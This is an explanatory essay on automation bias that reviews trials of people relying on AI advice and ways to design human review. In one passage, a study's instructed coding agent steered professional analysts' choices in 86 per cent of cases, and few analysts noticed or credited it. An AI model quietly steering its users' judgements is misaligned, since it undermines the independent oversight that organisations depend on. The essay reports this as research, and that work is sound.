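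One obvious remedy is to teach doctors how AI fails. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All of them could ignore ChatGPT and use conventional sources, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

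Three other physicians, who did not know which group each doctor was in, scored the answers. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with corrupted advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with corrupted advice.

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the whole loss fell on the three corrupted ones, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of them. At a more realistic error rate of one case in ten, the average loss would be about 3 points. A hospital needs the smaller figure to estimate the overall effect and the larger one to judge the danger to a patient who gets wrong advice.

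Every doctor in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced over-reliance, only that it didn't eliminate it. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether corrupted advice was worse than no advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later, similar test of a behavioural nudge on 72 trained doctors.

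### An assistant that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a trial in Madrid that included an unaided group and used the system's own errors rather than planted ones. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctor. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

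The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, at least one was right in 74.6 per cent of aided consultations and 62.3 per cent of unaided consultations, a gain of 12.3 points (margin of error 2.7 to 22.6). For the first diagnosis alone, the gain was 9.2 points and could have been due to chance. Aided consultations took 10.7 per cent longer on average (364 seconds instead of 329).

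The table compares how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's when the advice was visible and when it was hidden, separately for right and wrong advice.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Assistant was wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Seeing the advice raised doctors' agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and 16 or 17 points when it was wrong. This suggests that the doctors had trouble telling right advice from wrong, and that they gained overall mainly because the assistant was right more often than not. After adjustment, agreement with wrong advice rose by 17 points, but the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 3 to a rise of 37, so the evidence for over-reliance is inconclusive.

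In difficult diagnosis, rejecting wrong advice is often not enough to prevent an error. The aided doctors' first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations, and 73 of these matched a correct suggestion. That leaves at most 6 right diagnoses from the 22 consultations in which the assistant was wrong and the doctor did not follow it.

The 12-point gain probably overstates what the assistant would add in an ordinary clinic. Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and did not let the doctors look anything up. In an exploratory analysis, the gain was 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases, while in the easiest quarter the doctors with the assistant did about 8 points worse. But the researchers had defined a hard case as one that unaided doctors in the same trial got wrong. Some of those doctors may have been unlucky, which would make the assistant look more useful on "hard" cases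 and less useful on "easy" ones than it is.

The doctors rated the assistant 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, although they seem to have followed much of its wrong advice.

### When there is no right answer

Many important decisions have no correct answer to check advice against. For example, an analyst may have to choose between two reasonable ways of measuring a programme's success. Accepting the system's suggestion is then neither over-reliance nor appropriate reliance in the usual sense, because both terms depend on whether the advice was right.

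Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found a way to study such decisions in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. In their trial, which Anthropic published in October 2026, 50 professional analysts used the company's Claude Code agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four choices the analysts faced: whether to measure yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs, which statistical method to use, which farms to include, and whether to count large farms more than small ones.

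A coin flip decided which side the agent would favour on each choice and on the final recommendation, and the analysts did not know this. The agent's instructions were to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other side.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts agreed with the agent 86 per cent of the time. A coin flip had determined which option the agent favoured, so analysts who ignored it would have agreed with it 50 per cent of the time. The share of analysts choosing a given option was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. One would expect the same result if the agent had determined 72 per cent of the choices and the analysts had split evenly on the rest.

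KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77 per cent of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts therefore probably had no opinion to give up. But the agent also changed minds. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 per cent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

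The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. The agent also influenced the recommendation indirectly, because the earlier choices shape the estimate behind it. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based on the coin flips alone were correct for 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. A reviewer who checked only whether the analyst had personally made the final recommendation would have missed most of this influence.

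The analysts' own accounts would not have helped much either. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

The analysts may not have done anything wrong. Someone with no preference between two sound methods can reasonably take a competent adviser's suggestion. The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes.

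The harm comes when an organisation mistakes the analysts' agreement for independent judgement. In a separate check, where the agent was not told to take a side, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If ten analysts all use it and reach the same conclusion, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion.

The 86 per cent is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the agent was instructed to argue for one side and rarely explained why an expert might prefer the other. The trial used a single task with invented data, and the analysts were new to farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limitations are unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points, but the figure for a neutral agent could be much lower.

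An organisation can use the same method on its own staff by varying the system's suggestions at random and measuring how often staff follow them. It can do this without knowing the right answers. Where the suggestions have a large effect on decisions, staff are relying on the system, and the organisation can then decide which of those decisions need someone's own judgement.

### Rejecting good advice

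Doctors who overrule a machine may look independent even when they are rejecting correct advice. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists taking part. On average, giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance. They often overrode its confident predictions and did not know when to defer to the tool or trust themselves.

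People may react to the source of advice as well as its content. In a 2026 grading experiment in PNAS Nexus, the label "AI" changed how experts made corrections. By contrast, Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Because the label's effect seems to vary, testers should describe the source of the advice exactly as the finished product will.

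The most extensive evidence on whether people and AI do better together is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. This shortfall was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but statistically significant.

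Within that average, when people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower the score. This happened in the worked example and with the hurricane forecasters whose storm tracks were less accurate than the model's. A likely reason is that people who are better than the AI can recognise its mistakes, while people who are worse have to guess which advice to reject. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating content such as text or images.

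The experiments in the meta-analysis ended in 2023, so they largely predate current language models. Newer systems will more often outperform the people they assist, which makes the second situation more common. Later trials have not produced clear evidence that people and systems working together outperform both the people alone and the systems alone. Goh and colleagues found that doctors using GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone, and Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between the aided doctors and the assistant alone.

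Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when people can easily check it. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked and judge whether it is a tumour, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. Sánchez's explanation fits the results, although no trial has tested it directly. If it is right, a system that points to evidence may be more useful than a more accurate one that only gives conclusions.

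### From test cases to real work

Doctors who read written cases in a study have no other patients waiting, which makes over-reliance less likely than in real work, but it may be more likely because nobody suffers if they answer wrongly. They also know they are being watched, and they see far more wrong advice than usual. Because these differences can affect over-reliance in opposite directions, researchers cannot simply adjust the study's result up or down to predict what will happen in a clinic.

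*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites an older study of real patients whose heart tracings had been wrongly read by software as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and about a tenth of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart drugs or blood thinners. The acceptance rate is well below the 57 per cent agreement with wrong advice in Madrid, but this doesn't show that doctors are more careful in practice, because the tasks were too different. For example, a doctor can check a heart tracing directly.

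Another trial looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot that patients used before specialist appointments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt its content. The result suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it can't rule out over-reliance. If the chatbot's output usually matched what doctors would have written anyway, their notes would look the same even if they accepted all of it, including its occasional mistakes.

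Breast screening provides the best comparison between experiments and real work because researchers have studied it in both settings. In the experiments, wrong or missing prompts badly misled the people reading the mammograms. In Sweden, a trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

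Slightly fewer cancers were found between screening rounds with the AI than without it (1.55 compared with 1.76 per 1,000 women), although the difference could have been due to chance. If the radiologists had stopped looking where the AI marked nothing, this rate should have risen. They may still have missed some cancers that they would have seen without the AI, but those misses did not outweigh the benefits of using it. The trial covered one national programme and one AI system, and did not measure deaths.

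The Swedish result is consistent with the experiments, which measured what happens when the AI is wrong, not how often it is wrong. A buyer can use simulated cases to find out which mistakes staff fail to notice, or to compare two versions of a screen, since both are tested under the same artificial conditions. To learn whether the system improves the work overall, the buyer needs a trial where people will use it, at its real error rate.

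## Designing the review so that people can disagree

Telling staff to be more careful will do little to stop them accepting wrong advice if they have two minutes for each case, or if rejecting the advice means filling in a form while accepting it takes one click. Changing how people review advice can help more, but nearly every change takes more of the reviewers' time, so the first thing to establish is how much time they have.

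### Time for each case

A hypothetical benefits office gets 1,000 recommendations a day from a system and has 20 reviewers, who each work eight hours. Together they have 9,600 minutes, or 9.6 minutes for each recommendation. If two people must check each one, they have 4.8 minutes apiece. If breaks and phone calls leave only six hours a day for reviewing, these figures fall to 7.2 and 3.6 minutes.

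The office then needs to know how long a real check takes. It can time a few experienced reviewers as they work through ordinary cases from the original records, with no target to meet. Published experiments are only a rough guide because tasks differ so much. Doctors in the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had about 75 minutes for six written cases, or 12.5 minutes each, while people in an online experiment on car prices spent little more than a minute on each car.

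Suppose the office's own figure is also 12.5 minutes. A thousand cases a day then need about 208 hours of review, and the office has 160. It could hire six more reviewers. It could have people review only 768 cases a day, choosing those where an error would do the most harm, and spot-check the rest. Or it could let claimants wait longer for a decision. With two checks per case, it would need about 52 reviewers in total or a limit of 384 cases a day.

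In *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough*, the consultancy BCG advises companies to include realistic review time in the business case. A system that seems to save money may not do so once the buyer counts the cost of the extra reviewers.

The worst choice is to leave the numbers as they are and call the result human review. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses Lavender, a system that Israel's military used to produce lists of potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some targets. The paper argues that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to check, the resulting errors were a wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

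### Experts under time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how time pressure affects experts. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour cells. The specialists first worked alone and then, after a two-week break, judged the same images with suggestions from a real AI model, which was very accurate on only about half of them. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half the images. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

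In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or 7 per cent, a specialist who had been right alone gave a wrong answer that matched the AI's. In 29, a specialist who had been wrong alone gave a right answer that matched the AI's. By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, but on average it brought the estimates closer to the truth. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Hurried specialists with the AI did a little better than unhurried ones without it, so time pressure can also be a reason to want an aid.

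The 7 per cent is a share of all the aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the specialists must have accepted a higher share of the wrong advice. But the AI may not have caused all 38 errors. Someone who judges a borderline image twice may give one estimate above 25 per cent and one below it without any advice, and no group repeated the task unaided.

These errors were as common with the countdown as without it (19 each), but they were larger with it, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. With so few cases, chance could easily produce that difference. The evidence is firmer that the specialists relied on the AI more when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

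### Judging before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have the reviewer record an answer before the software shows its recommendation. The reviewer can then compare the two, and any disagreement is obvious. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, concludes from earlier research that such measures reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence and three such measures failed, particularly among people who don't much enjoy hard thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions studies in which forcing people to reflect made the bias worse.

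The method adds work, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. A reviewer who has to do this 50 times a day may start typing anything that gets past the screen. It is probably better to save the method for cases where an error would be serious, and to spend more time on those where the reviewer's first answer differs from the system's.

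### Showing the evidence first

A gentler method is to show reviewers the evidence before the recommendation, without requiring them to give their own answer first. A benefits reviewer would read the payslips and the claimant's letter before seeing a recommendation to stop payment. This adds little time, since a proper check includes reading these documents anyway.

The evidence for designing reviews so that people can disagree is mostly indirect. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that people making hiring decisions did better with separate ratings of each candidate's qualities than with a single overall score. *AI Watchdog* describes a tool that split a data analysis into steps and assumptions that users could edit, which made the work easier to check and correct.

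People can still ignore evidence in plain view. In a 1992 flight simulation that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters did so, although their instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

Jovchevski and colleagues therefore recommend "defeaters", messages that point to reasons to doubt the advice. If a system diagnoses one disease, a defeater might show the blood results that fit a different one. Another kind warns that the underlying data may be unreliable. Officials reportedly ignored warnings of this kind about old intelligence before the Minab strike, so defeaters can fail too. The researchers accept that too many defeaters would overload people or become a formality. Showing only the strongest objection might help, but a designer would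 have to test that with the system's users.

### Confidence signals

Reviewers can use a confidence signal to decide which advice to examine closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, as in the group's earlier trial. This time everyone's recommendations contained serious errors in three cases, and only the treatment group got help spotting them.

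The help showed doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests and put a percentage and a traffic light beside each recommendation. Three language models from different companies had rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. Red meant an average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange an average above that but under 100 per cent, and green complete confidence from all three models.

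Doctors with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points, so the signals may recover roughly half the loss, though the two trials involved different doctors.

The trial is the best evidence for any of the remedies here because it was randomised and tested doctors on realistic cases. But the score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the doctors rejected more wrong advice or made better use of correct advice. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. One of the three models that rated the advice was a version of ChatGPT itself. Models may detect an error planted by a researcher more easily than one they would make themselves, and an error that all three share would get a green light.

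A good signal can also help an office divide its time. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily recommendations are wrong, and the signal marks 40 of them red, along with 95 correct ones. Reviewers could spend 30 minutes on each of the 135 red cases and still have 6.4 minutes for each of the other 865. But they may stop examining the unmarked cases, which include the remaining ten errors.

### Explanations

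Many designers hope that if a system explains its advice, people will be better able to see when it is wrong. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested this online with 200 people, who judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car most influenced the AI. The AI's real accuracy was 98 per cent, but the researchers altered the data to make it wrong half the time. On average, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one once in the twelve tasks, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

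Participants who found the AI transparent, meaning that they felt they understood it, followed more of its advice, both right and wrong. For wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model separates two opposing links. Perceived transparency was directly associated with following less wrong advice (−0.255). But it was also associated with trusting the AI's competence and holding it responsible for the result, both of which were associated with following more wrong advice (+0.428 together). The net link was therefore positive (+0.173).

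That is a reason to be wary of feeling informed, but it doesn't show that explanations mislead people. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but measured trust and responsibility by questionnaire after the tasks, so people who had followed the AI a lot may have justified their choices by rating it as competent. The direct link between getting explanations and following wrong advice was much weaker, with a correlation of only 0.105, which could well be chance in a sample of 200.

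Other research suggests that explanations do not always reduce over-reliance. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which explaining why an automated aid might make mistakes increased people's trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many mistakes as they had. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone.

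The five studies fit Sánchez's suggestion that advice helps most when people can easily check it. For a benefits reviewer, a link to the bank statement line showing undeclared income is more useful than a paragraph of general reasoning, which takes longer to read and may make the advice more persuasive without making it easier to check.

### A second reader

A second reader judges the same case without knowing the first reader's answer, and the two discuss any disagreement. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the standard of care was reading by two radiologists. This method takes twice as much time, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how independent the readers are.

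Suppose a reader with 9.6 minutes to check wrong advice accepts it 70 per cent of the time. Two such readers, if they err independently, would both accept it only 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). But splitting the 9.6 minutes into two checks of 4.8 may make each reader less careful. If each then accepts 84 per cent of wrong advice, both accept about 71 per cent, which is no better than one reader with the full 9.6 minutes.

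The trial with professional analysts suggested that readers who see the same recommendation tend to make the same mistakes, so it is better if one of them does not see the system's advice. An office that can't do this for every case could choose the 200 where an error would do the most harm. That would bring the total to 1,200 checks a day, with 8 minutes for each.

The traffic-light trial used other AI models as the second reader, which is much cheaper. They can check everything in seconds but may miss the same things the first model missed.

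### Permission to say "I don't know"

When a reviewer can't tell whether the advice is right, the honest response is to leave the question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to make up, and the model they used was almost always wrong.

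In the groups with no money at stake, people without AI declined to answer between 17 and 44 per cent of the questions, depending on the experiment. People with AI available declined between 1 and 6 per cent, but they got only 9 per cent right, compared with 28 per cent without AI. Confidence, which one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when AI was available. Some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically.

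These experiments exaggerate the danger of ordinary advice, because it is sensible for people to decline to answer less often when they expect an AI to be right. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test a model that was usually right, and a wrong answer about a turtle harms nobody. Still, all participants could say "I don't know", and they hardly ever did when they saw an AI's answer. Adding a button for this is therefore unlikely to be enough.

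Reviewers need a useful alternative to agreeing, and it must not be more trouble than agreeing. A benefits reviewer who is unsure could pass the case to a specialist while payments continue. If reviewers did this with 50 cases a day and each took a specialist an hour, those cases would take up 50 of the office's 160 hours, leaving 6.6 minutes for the first look at each of the 1,000 cases. If the office doesn't set those 50 hours aside, the specialists' queue will grow and managers will start asking reviewers why they can't decide.

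### Rewards for accuracy

In three of the film experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. They asked for the AI's advice somewhat less often when asking was optional. Among people with AI, the share of right answers rose from 7–11 per cent to 14–17 per cent. They still declined only 2–8 per cent of the questions, compared with 21–41 per cent for people who had the same incentives but no AI.

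These rewards did not ask for much caution. If a right answer earns *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, answering pays on average when the chance of being right is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

When a correct answer earns ten cents and a wrong one loses ten cents, people can expect to gain by answering if they are more than 50 per cent sure, so those who felt 74 per cent confident had good reason to answer. To make them decline unless they were 90 per cent sure, the penalty would have to be nine times the reward. Even then, people who wrongly feel certain would still answer, because a penalty can't correct false confidence.

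What the organisation measures also matters. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research by Skitka and others in which people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Being accountable for a different part of the task did not help. Reminding people that the final decision is theirs doesn't change how anyone will judge their work, and it didn't help in the hiring research that BrainFacts reports.

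Many workplaces reward agreement without meaning to. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers in which many said they did not find risk-assessment tools especially reliable but liked using them because it reduced their own professional risk. If only people who reject advice have to justify themselves, accepting it will be the safe choice. An office can ask for a one-line reason whether people accept or reject the advice, and count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike. Paying people to reject advice would only make them rely on it too little.

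### When deferring to a system is wrong

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that following a machine can be a moral failure as well as a source of error. They distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, which is negligence, someone follows advice without looking at easily available evidence. In the strong kind, which they call deference, someone has seen evidence against the advice but follows it because it comes from the system.

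They have two main objections to it. The person gives up some autonomy, by acting against their own judgement or no longer seeing themselves as entitled to decide, and fails in a duty to those the decision affects. Organisations keep a person involved in grave decisions so that somebody weighs the reasons in the particular case. "The system is usually right" is a reason to trust the system, but it isn't a reason why this patient should go home or this building is a fair target. A person who merely approves the advice only appears to exercise judgement, which the researchers consider worse than an openly automatic decision with the same result.

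Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95 per cent of the time, a doctor does so 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 23 per cent of cases, with the system right in 19 per cent of all cases and the doctor right in 4 per cent. The system is therefore right in about 83 per cent of their disagreements. A doctor who always insisted on their own view would harm many more patients than one who always deferred, and it is hard to see how insisting would show the patients more respect.

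Jovchevski and colleagues concede that deference can be rational where a system reliably does much better than people and nobody can check its answer in a reasonable time. They object to deferring after seeing evidence that the advice is wrong. But the system's record is also evidence, and sometimes it is stronger than what the doctor has noticed.

Their best example is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income can probably repay. The officer knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants, but still accepts its high-risk rating. If the system is right only 60 per cent of the time on these applicants, the officer is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the system is right in only about 27 per cent of their disagreements. The officer's mistake is to rely on a track record that doesn't apply to the case, which seems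 a better account of the moral failure than deference itself. A reviewer can defer responsibly after asking whether the system handles this kind of case well and whether its data leaves out anything about this one.

The evidence that people defer in the strong sense is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues point to the pathology experiment, but those specialists had given their own estimates two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a more convincing experiment from 2024, in which players in a game of trust first judged how likely their partner was to cooperate. Among players who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6 per cent chose to trust the partner without advice, and 44 per cent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

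As a remedy, Jovchevski and colleagues propose "Reflection Machines", software that prompts the reviewer with questions about why the system might recommend this, what else could explain the facts, and what the advice leaves out. They intend the questions to slow the reviewer down, and they admit that people may come to treat them as a formality. The delay also affects claimants, who wait longer for a decision. One extra minute on each of 1,000 cases adds nearly 17 hours, or about two working days for one reviewer. An organisation can justify that where the system is known to be weak or an error would be grave, but slowing down every decision so that reviewers feel more responsible is much harder to defend.

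### Bored reviewers in banks

Giving reviewers more time doesn't help if they have stopped paying attention. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that people in banking have begun to worry about inattentive staff who miss the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

Reviewing becomes duller as the system becomes more accurate. If 20 reviewers share 1,000 cases a day, each checks 50. If the system is right 99.5 per cent of the time, each reviewer sees an average of one error every four working days. On most days, a reviewer who approved every case without reading it would appear to have done excellent work. Few people can search carefully for something so rare, and telling them to concentrate is unlikely to change that.

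To reduce boredom, a bank could give reviewers fewer routine cases and more that need thought. Software could close routine alerts about suspicious payments, with people checking a sample, while reviewers use customers' records to investigate the doubtful ones. Reviewers could also alternate between reviewing and other tasks, or handle some cases from start to finish without the system. The bank might occasionally insert a wrong output to see whether staff notice, as BCG suggests. These ideas are reasonable, but so far there is better evidence for the concern about boredom in banks than for any way of reducing it.

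### Decisions due in seconds, minutes or days

The right remedies depend largely on how soon somebody must act. The table gives the most practical form of each remedy, though in some cases it is more practical not to use the remedy at all.

| Remedy | Seconds | Minutes | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Not practical | For costly or doubtful cases | For every serious case |
| Evidence first | One key reading beside the alert | The main facts and the strongest objection | The full file before the advice |
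| Confidence signal | A colour tied to an action | A guide to where to spend time | A way to choose cases for specialists |
| Explanation | None | A pointer to something easy to check | Reasons with links to the records |
| Second reader | Another automatic check | A colleague, for selected cases | A person who has not seen the advice |
| "I don't know" | A safe default action | A quick call to a specialist | More evidence before deciding |
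| Rewards for accuracy | Based on many past decisions | Based on many past decisions | Based on reviewed cases and outcomes |

When reviewers have only minutes, as in an emergency department, a confidence signal is the best starting point because randomised studies support it and it takes almost no time to read. For decisions such as ending a family's benefits, where reviewers may have days, an independent judgement by someone who has not seen the advice is worth the extra work.

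With only seconds to decide, people can do little more than obey or refuse. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflective questions don't suit such decisions, and point to military designs in which people make moral judgements earlier in the operation. An operator and a commander can agree in advance which targets the system may engage, where it may engage them, and what it should do when the data conflict. A button that gives the operator three seconds to object can help stop an obvious mistake, but it can't replace that earlier decision.

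## Staying able to decide when the system fails or is withdrawn

Careful review of a system's advice doesn't help when the system gives none. An organisation can get stuck in three ways. Its staff may no longer know how to make the decision themselves. The software may stop working when nobody has planned another way to do the job. Or the organisation may be unable to change supplier because only one company's product fits its systems. Each problem needs its own preparation, since practice, for example, keeps up staff's skills but won't replace a cancelled contract.

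### The hardest cases and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument about lost skill in factories and cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, leaving the operator to watch the machine and handle the cases that were too hard to automate. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have had less practice.

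Operators need practice to maintain their knowledge as well as their manual skill, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know what is happening now. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone who has only been watching must take over with very little information. Bainbridge adds that the first people to supervise an automated plant had previously run it by hand, and that later generations can't be expected to have their skills. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

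### Two studies of skill and learning

Bainbridge's case rests mostly on reasoning, and direct measurements are still rare. Sánchez found only one study of whether doctors do worse without AI after working with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced software to mark possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They counted only examinations done without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5).

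The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so something else may have changed between the two periods. For instance, if staff tended to use the software on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for several factors. But three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully, which would be easier to correct.

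Even a real loss would not be a good reason to remove the software. In a separate randomised trial, similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. If both results held at one hospital, the software would have to be off for about 70 per cent of examinations before the loss outweighed the gain. The hospital would still have a duty to improve care for patients examined while the software was off.

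AI may also stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior software engineers wrote code with Trio, a programming tool new to them. Some could use an AI assistant that would produce the correct code if asked. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, this group averaged 50 per cent, while those who had coded by hand averaged 67 per cent. The AI group had finished the coding only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

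The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill people most need for checking a machine's work. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned. Twelve engineers who relied on the assistant to write or repair their code averaged under 40 per cent on the quiz, while another twelve, who asked it for explanations or about concepts, averaged 65 per cent or more. However, the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the second group may have been keener to learn to begin with. The quiz also came too soon to show what anyone would remember a month later.

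Neither study shows what happens to officials or managers, whose work differs from looking for adenomas many times a week or taking a coding quiz with right answers. An official may order only two evacuations in a career, and so has little practice to lose. A manager who asks an assistant to compare bids might get worse at comparing them, or might learn from the assistant. Bainbridge's reasoning justifies testing for such losses, but not assuming that they have happened.

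### The 2003 blackout

Skilled staff can still fail if they don't know the system has stopped. On 14 August 2003, a power cut spread through eight US states and part of Canada and left 50 million people without electricity. The Register (2004) reported that the official investigation listed the silent failure of an alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, as one of the direct causes.

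At 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. No more alarms reached the control room, and nothing warned the operators that the program had stopped. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate readings, so anyone who had known about the fault could have checked the screens by hand.

At 14:32, a neighbouring company phoned FirstEnergy to say that one of the lines between them had briefly switched itself off. FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. At 14:41, the main server failed and passed its work, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff received automatic messages about both failures but did not tell the control room. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server, and their checks showed every program running. The alarm program was still frozen, which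 they would have learned if they had asked the operators.

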